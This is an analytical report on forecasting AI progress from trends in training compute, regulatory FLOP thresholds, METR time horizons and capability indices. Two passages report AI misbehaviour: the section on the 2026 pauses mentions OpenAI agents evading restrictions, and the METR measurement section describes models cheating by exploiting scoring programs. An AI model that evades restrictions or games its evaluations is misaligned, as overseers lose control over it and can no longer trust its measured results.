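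Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar speed limit in a different model. In this model, improvements feed on themselves if the research productivity they add outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. Faster research speeds up this amplification only until the delay before improved systems are used in research becomes the bottleneck. The amplification can also be temporary, because progress may become too difficult near the limits of a research approach for improvements to keep feeding on themselves. Burtsev adds that rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification, since more money or computing power can also produce it.

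Even without an explosion, growth can be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' central estimates, Li and colleagues find that the logarithm of $A$ eventually doubles about every six months, so each doubling of $A$ takes less time than the last. Starting from a constant level, $A$ would pass a threshold ten doublings away after about 33 months. It would take 15 or 16 months without the delay, and 45 months with steady exponential growth.

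## What do trends in training compute support?

Training compute should be one of the easier quantities to forecast. Unlike the quality of AI software, it has a natural unit, the single arithmetic operation (FLOP), and some of the thresholds that matter are exact numbers written into law. It has also grown quickly for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts compute trends among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware.

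The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed $10^{25}$ in 2023, and xAI's Grok 3 was the first model known to pass $10^{26}$, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A 2023 American executive order had also used $10^{26}$, but President Trump revoked it a month before Grok 3 came out.

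Regulators also have to consider the models that cross a threshold after the first one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, projected that about 30 notable models would be above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An average model would then exceed a threshold that only the world's largest model exceeded in 2025.

### The growth rate and what it implies

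The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November 2026). Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The drift is about 2.3 doublings a year, more than twice the fast drift in the running example.

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. A run of $10^{28}$ FLOP would be 20 times larger. If the largest run grows by a factor of $G$ each year, reaching that size takes $\ln 20/\ln G$ years.

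| Growth per year | Wait from $5\times10^{26}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP | Date, counting from Grok 4 | Date, if the record is still $5\times10^{26}$ at the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.7 years | early 2027 | late 2028 |
| Fivefold | 1.9 years | spring 2027 | late 2028 |
| Fourfold | 2.2 years | autumn 2027 | early 2029 |
| Threefold | 2.7 years | spring 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| Twofold | 4.3 years | late 2029 | spring 2031 |

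Varying the growth rate across its 90 percent interval moves the crossing by only half a year. That precision is misleading, because the interval measures how well past data determine past growth and does not allow for growth slowing to threefold or twofold.

The interval may also be too narrow as a description of the past. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Using only the data since February 2022, it found 4.4-fold growth, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8, which is more than nine times as wide on a logarithmic scale. If compute followed a random walk, using a record about one-sixth as long would make the interval only two and a half times as wide. A straight-line fit narrows the interval much faster as the record lengthens, because it assumes that shocks fade. If shocks persist, as they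 did for technology costs, the long record determines the growth rate less precisely than the narrow interval implies.

A rough hindcast shows how large the errors can be. GPT-4 used about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP in March 2023. Fivefold annual growth from there would have reached $10^{26}$ FLOP in March 2024, but Grok 3 crossed that threshold eleven months later. GPT-4 was unusually large for its time, so a forecast from the trend line would have given a later date. Still, nearly a year is a large error in a one-year forecast of such a steep trend.

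### A record that developers choose to break

Unlike a random walk, the compute used in the largest training run so far can never fall, because a smaller run leaves the record unchanged. Plotting only the records therefore hides much of the variation in the size of training runs. A first crossing is also easier because only one developer has to exceed the threshold, whatever the others decide.

Those decisions do not resemble coin tosses. OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, its first stage of training alone would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

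Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to a change in training methods. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then refine it for particular uses (post-training). Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New ways of training models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could replace one with $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and more time, and it was under competitive pressure to release a model soon.

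OpenAI's total research spending on compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but a smaller share went to the final training run because experiments took up more. A forecaster who assumed that more computing power would lead to a larger final run would have been wrong about GPT-5, even with perfect information about the chips.

Epoch AI expected the departure from the trend to be brief. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, after which developers could keep scaling it only by making the whole run bigger. The next flagship would therefore probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but this prediction can't be checked because there is no public figure for the model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most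 AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) described the data on closed models since early 2025 as limited, and in September Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

The missing data leave a forecaster unsure how far away the threshold is. If compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run by November 2026 took about $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP, and $10^{28}$ was six months away. If Grok 4 still held the record, $10^{28}$ was almost two years away at the same growth rate. Better estimates of the growth rate would not close that gap.

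A company could also cross the threshold without anyone outside it knowing. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least $10^{27}$ FLOP before June 2027, and settles the question largely from Epoch's public estimates. The model has to be published by then, so a forecaster who was right about the training run could still be marked wrong. It is also unclear, when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, whether the compute behind the large model counts towards the smaller one.

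### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also decide to stop training. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In late September, after further incidents in which its agents evaded restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering the training of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That account, the latest public one, gives no date for resuming.

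If compute grows fivefold a year, losing two weeks leaves it about 6 percent below where it would have been. Even a six-month pause need not set compute back six months, because construction of data centers can continue during the pause and the first training run afterwards can be larger. If only one developer pauses, another can set the next record. But a lasting limit observed by all the leading developers would act as a ceiling, and whether governments or companies will agree on one cannot be predicted from past growth.

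### Chips, power and money

Physical capacity is easier to check than intentions. It is usually measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip. In its 2025 projections, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 achieves roughly half its theoretical speed at one common level of precision, or about $5\times10^{14}$ operations a second. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. These figures give a rough idea of what each threshold requires.

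| Size of run | H100 equivalents needed for a 100-day run | Time needed on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 230,000 | 15 days |
| $10^{28}$ FLOP | 2.3 million | 5 months |
| $10^{29}$ FLOP | 23 million | 4 years |

The requirements could be two or three times higher or lower, depending on how efficiently the chips run. Colossus 2 also has several users, and no developer is likely to give a whole site to one run. But hardware no longer prevents a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that in December 2025 a Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, which together use about as much compute as training Grok 4 did.

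Larger sites take about two years to build, so forecasters can see some of the coming changes in advance, which they cannot do with a random walk. The record for computing power at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but in June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the record to return to the trend around the end of that year, when two sites with 3.5 and 3.7 million H100 equivalents are due to open. Satellite images and building permits show that the flat year is probably a gap between projects, though someone who saw only the record would take it for a slowdown. Construction can also run late.

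Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that run lengths may stop growing around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. A run that lasts too long wastes money, because its developer could have started later with better chips and methods. If run lengths stopped growing, fivefold growth in compute would become roughly threefold.

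Chip supply is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before a new generation of chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip supply 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. The share started small, so it can keep doubling for a while, but not indefinitely.

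The leading developers have the same problem with their total computing power. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the working total at the end of 2025. If their share is 20 percent and these rates continue, that share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's.

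The industry would then have to more than double its investment every year to sustain fourfold growth. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 analysis in which the capital spending of five large technology companies was about to exceed their operating cash flow. They can borrow the difference, but lenders will want to see returns. Epoch's researcher doubts that such growth could continue unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. Power is also a constraint. Fivefold growth, or nearly that, would require around 50 gigawatts for training alone by 2030, about half the power Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centers to have.

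These limits constrain runs of $10^{29}$ FLOP and beyond much more than runs of $10^{28}$. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, so a run 20 times larger, or about $10^{28}$ FLOP, would cost about $4.5 billion two years after Grok 4. Leading developers can afford that, since OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If developers spent no more on a run than Grok 4 cost, they would need seven and a half years of chip improvements to reach $10^{28}$ FLOP.

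### What slower compute would do to capability

Compute matters mainly because of what the resulting models can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown would affect the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate. Their derivation begins with the assumption that the time horizon $H$ depends only on effective compute, which is the training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms $A$. If $g$ stands for a growth rate, then

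$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1 percent.

Algorithms improve through research, and the only input to research in this model is the compute $E$ that developers spend on experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

As in the previous section, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find and $\lambda$ the returns to research effort. Dividing by $A$ shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $E^\lambda/A^\beta$. This ratio is steady only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so $g_A$ settles at $(\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate $g$, the result is

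$$g_H = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so $\gamma$ must have been roughly constant too. If $\gamma$ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The proportionality follows more from the assumptions than from historical evidence. Two quantities that each grow at a constant rate are always in proportion, whether or not one causes the other, and there was no long slowdown in compute to show what follows one. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, and one slope for both families explained about 91 percent of the variation. However, the line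 flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

The more consequential assumption is that only compute limits research. This rules out the software explosion described in the previous section, so the forecast no longer applies if one starts. Including human researchers changes the result less. When Whitfill and colleagues add them to the model, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

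The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. On that path, compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, they would reach them seven years later than on the old trend.

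The higher standard is delayed longer because more of the distance to it falls in the slow period. If growth halves two years from now, a threshold that was four years away will be six years away, and one that was six years away will be ten. The flattening that appeared in the model families would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues include it, the delay to one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

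OpenAI's later plans fit the fast part of this path. The $50 billion it plans to spend in 2026 is three times what it spent in 2025, and it expects its data centers to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12, power would grow 2.5-fold a year. If chips keep improving at the same rate, computing power would grow a little over threefold a year, compared with about fourfold before. But these plans stop at 2027, and the projected delays come from what happens after 2028, so the plans neither confirm nor rule out the slowdown. Some slowdown around then is likely whatever OpenAI now intends, because of the argument about developers' share of world compute.

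### Which crossings are near-certain

A training run will almost certainly have crossed $10^{27}$ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is only one doubling from Grok 4, the largest site could supply that much compute in about two weeks, and many developers can afford it. A developer may well have crossed it already without publishing the figure, so public confirmation by that date is less certain.

The trend reaches $10^{28}$ in 2027, but the end of 2028 is a safer guess for when the chance of such a model will be better than even. Epoch's scenarios of May 2025 put the first one in 2027, 2028 or 2029, and the 2029 scenario assumes that investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion. A probability of about 90 percent by the end of 2030 seems reasonable. Most of the remaining doubt is about choices that could prevent such a large training run. Developers may again find a cheaper way to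 improve their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or a lasting restriction may stop the largest runs. If the chance of such a restriction is 2 percent a year, the interruption formula lowers the probability by about 4 percentage points over a two-year wait.

Trends in training compute don't make a $10^{29}$ FLOP training run nearly certain by any date. Counting from Grok 4, such a run would come in late 2028 if training compute grew fivefold a year, in 2030 if it grew threefold and in 2033 if it grew twofold. A 100-day run of that size would need more computing power than all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 could provide, and even a nine-month run would need more than twice the computing power of the largest site now planned for early 2028.

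## What do trends in AI capability support?

AI capability has no natural unit like the FLOP. The most widely used substitute is the time horizon, which Whitfill and colleagues forecast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

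### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores every attempt. METR times skilled contractors on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that 29 percent of the tasks have no usable times, so an expert's estimate is used instead.

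The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$.

A model's time horizons at 50 percent and 80 percent reliability can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who requires 80 percent reliability has to wait 14 months longer for the same task length than one who accepts 50 percent.

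A model with a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks may also solve some of them every time and others never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Three doubling times and the dates they give

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview set the next record in March 2026, with a horizon that METR reported as "at least 16 hours".

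The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on where the record starts. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. METR (2026) revised the series in January, with a larger set of tasks and new estimates for 14 of its 33 models. The revised doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. More recent estimates are around four months.

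These periods overlap, so their drift estimates are not independent. The shortest period has the fewest models and the least certain drift, but the longest includes years in which developers trained models very differently. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. If so, the drift behind the 89-day figure will soon decrease.

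A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings above it. Starting from March 2026, the different rates give these dates:

| Doubling time | One work-month | One work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | late November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | February 2030 |

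This calculation extends each trend in a straight line, with no fluctuations, pauses in training or slowdown in compute, so it is not a forecast. It also uses a lower bound as if it were a measurement. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table should be one doubling time earlier.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

These dates are for when AI reaches given task lengths, but people who cite the trend usually care about an event, such as AI becoming able to do a programmer's job. Nobody knows what time horizon that requires. If the estimated threshold is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, which is three months at the fastest rate in the table and seven months at the slowest.

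The earlier formulas show when this matters more than chance. Suppose the distance to the threshold has mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $s_a$, and is independent of the path. Averaging the inverse Gaussian variance over the possible distances, and adding the variance of the mean wait $a/\mu$, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{\bar a\,\sigma^2}{\mu^3} + \frac{s_a^2}{\mu^2}.$$

The second term is larger when $s_a > \sigma\sqrt{D}$, where $D = \bar a/\mu$ is the expected wait. With the running example's volatility of 1, the threshold would have to be uncertain by a factor of about 9 in either direction for a ten-year wait, or 2.7 for a two-year wait. Collecting more data on the trend does not reduce the error that comes from uncertainty about the threshold.

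The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has had to choose such a threshold. Its models forecast when the first "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, at first assumed that this required a time horizon of three years, but in 2026 he cut the requirement to one year. This change of 1.6 doublings alone makes the predicted crossing about six months earlier if horizons double every four months, and about eleven months earlier if they double every 207 days.

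### Doublings that get shorter

The project's time-horizon models also allow faster-than-exponential growth. In the original version, each doubling could take 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, as with von Foerster's population curve. Here that time is ten times as long as the first doubling, which the table sets at four months.

| Present horizon | Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
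|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 work-year | 28 months | 21 months |
| 16 hours | 3 work-years | 34 months | 24 months |
| 16 minutes | 1 work-year | 51 months | 30 months |
| Any | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the choice between one year and three matters less, because the later doublings pass quickly. But the present horizon also matters less. Starting from 16 minutes instead of 16 hours delays the crossing by only nine months, and doesn't change the date when the horizon becomes infinite.

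In a long 2025 critique of the AI 2027 model, the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that the forecast hardly responds to what models can do today, so its date comes mainly from the assumed shape of the curve. Titotal found little support for that shape in the data or in the arguments given for it. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, accepted some of the criticisms and revised it, but he defended the shape. He argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He also argued that an AI that can do anything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon will have passed every finite length by then, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential.

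Lifland's second argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. A trend that stays exponential until 2035 and then accelerates is as consistent with the argument as one that is already accelerating. METR compared curves for the models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project no longer relied mainly on time horizons. Its forecasters were unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Their simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that the uplift is now 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the required uplift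 is 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

This replaces an uncertain threshold with an uncertain starting point. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, but the wait is 44 months if the present uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey in April. In October, Anthropic employees guessed that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that figure were the coding uplift, the automated coder would be four months away. METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because one person's speed-up is not a speed-up of the whole company.

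The project's latest forecasts still span many years. Kokotajlo also compares real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60 percent chance that it arrives by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, so his median falls before 2030. His results from the model were 70 and nearly 90 percent, which he considered too confident. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out the risk of interruption, which is hard to treat as small after the pauses of 2026.

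### How much the measurement can move the date

None of METR's 230 or so tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR (2026) noted in February that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

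Alexander Barry of METR examined how much the results depend on the statistical method. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Other choices matter more. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects the drop comes from a handful of tasks of a kind the model happens to be good at.

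Better performance can also lower the estimated horizon. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve had fallen gently to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, which kept it high for long tasks. Without those failures, it fell more steeply and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length.

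Errors in the human times also inflate the horizons of the best models. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, so the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose measured times are too high. His rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30 percent, though he can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

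Models also sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR has to decide how to count those runs. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted them.

The next table converts the main discrepancies into time, at one doubling every four months.

| Source of the discrepancy | Time horizon | Doublings | Shift in the crossing date |
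|---|---|---|---|
| Curve-fitting correction | Up to 20% lower | 0.3 | 1 month |
| Opus 4.6 with or without public tasks | 12 or 7.2 hours | 0.7 | 3 months |
| METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 15 months |
| Scoring of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to over 270 hours | 4.6 or more | 18 months or more |

When the horizon grows quickly, errors in measuring it have little effect on the forecast date. A 40 percent error shifts the date by only three months, compared with three years if the doubling time were four years. But the errors in the last two rows span as much time as the whole wait for a one-month horizon. They also make it hard to tell whether the trend has changed. Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of the previous leader, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that this apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

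### Is a doubling always the same size?

The method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, the same one for all the models, and it predicted held-out results better. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one.

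Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Some of the doublings in the GPT-4 era were easy in this sense. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the points lay almost exactly on METR's trend.

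This result matters most for tasks longer than those METR has tested. A steady drift in ability becomes a steady drift in the time horizon only where the conversion curve is straight, and nobody has data on its shape beyond about 30 hours. Models could pass from two days to two months very quickly if the curve has another flat stretch, or stay near one week for years if it has a steep one, even with ability rising at the same rate. The work-month and work-year lines in the first table lie in this untested range, so their distance from the present is uncertain even if the number of hours is exact.

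Some of the harder tasks now exist. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's series. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, but models did worse where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

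### Scores with a ceiling and scores without a threshold

Most benchmarks report a percentage of correct answers, which can't exceed 100. Suppose a model's ability grows at a steady rate, so that the logarithm of its odds of success on a typical question rises by 2 each year. Its yearly scores could then be 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. Someone watching the score would see slow progress, then a burst, then a plateau, although the underlying drift was constant. Extending the burst in a straight line gives a date for 100 percent that is too early, and it would also be wrong to read the plateau as a slowdown in the growth of ability.

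Forecasting when the score on a benchmark like this will cross 90 percent can be quite easy while the score is in the middle of its range. After the crossing, the benchmark can measure little further progress, and forecasters need a harder one. METR's task suite has the same problem at its upper end, though Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it still has plenty of room to measure progress if the required success rate is 80 or 95 percent.

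Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks on one open-ended scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports. The trend is steadier than most in this field, and it would be easy to forecast when the index will reach any given number.

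However, people don't agree on what score counts as general intelligence. At 14 points a year, two people who accept the same trend but place the threshold 42 points apart will disagree by three years about the date. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Nobody has shown that one point on a capability index is the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, the way one degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of warming. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the distances between them, and a straight line on the chart need not mean steady progress in anything else.

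One way to interpret the index is to convert it to time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, in line with METR's recent trend. But the rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so the agreement is not independent evidence, and any doubts about the measurements on long tasks also apply to the rule.

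The same kind of index is the main evidence that progress has sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of this to the use of AI in research. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. METR added that growth before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version.

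Forecasts for distant thresholds depend heavily on whether the drift has changed or the level has only jumped. A jump of 7 points on a trend of 14 points a year brings every later crossing forward by six months, while multiplying the drift by 1.9 cuts every later wait almost in half. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate since. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year is only 17 percent above Epoch AI's trend, and Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A modest acceleration across the industry seems better supported than a doubling. Epoch AI also found that the measured acceleration was concentrated in programming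 and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

### The score and the event

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about AI replacing workers. METR explains that a two-hour task is one that a newcomer without context could do in two hours, and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate an 8-hour working day. Someone who knows the project would often finish much faster, up to ten times faster by the estimate that Naam cites. Making up a factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon, or 13 months at the recent rate.

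OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeeded at real work that its researchers gave them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code for running models.

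METR's logistic curve, drawn through each month's two success rates, gives a rough horizon for this work. (The calculation treats the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.)

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50 percent horizon was far below METR's "at least 16 hours", but it grew at a fairly similar rate to the benchmark horizon. At that rate it would reach a work-month in about May 2029, compared with January 2027 to February 2028 for the benchmark. The 80 percent horizon barely grew. Extending its trend would put the work-month in the 2040s, but two success rates and seven months are too little evidence to support that forecast. On METR's benchmark, the two horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR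 expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If their growth rates differ in real work, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when people can leave a long task to an AI without checking it.

Naam reaches a similar conclusion. He puts the 80 percent horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and at about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the Capabilities Index give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He acknowledges that exponential growth can cover a gap of that size quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate, so if the gap stayed constant, the real-world crossing would follow the benchmark crossing by less than two years. But he argues that the gap is growing, in which case the delay would not be constant.

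The evidence for a growing gap is still limited. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given models different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks became harder, the figures understate the progress. The figures could also overstate it, because people learn which tasks an agent can do and stop giving it the others.

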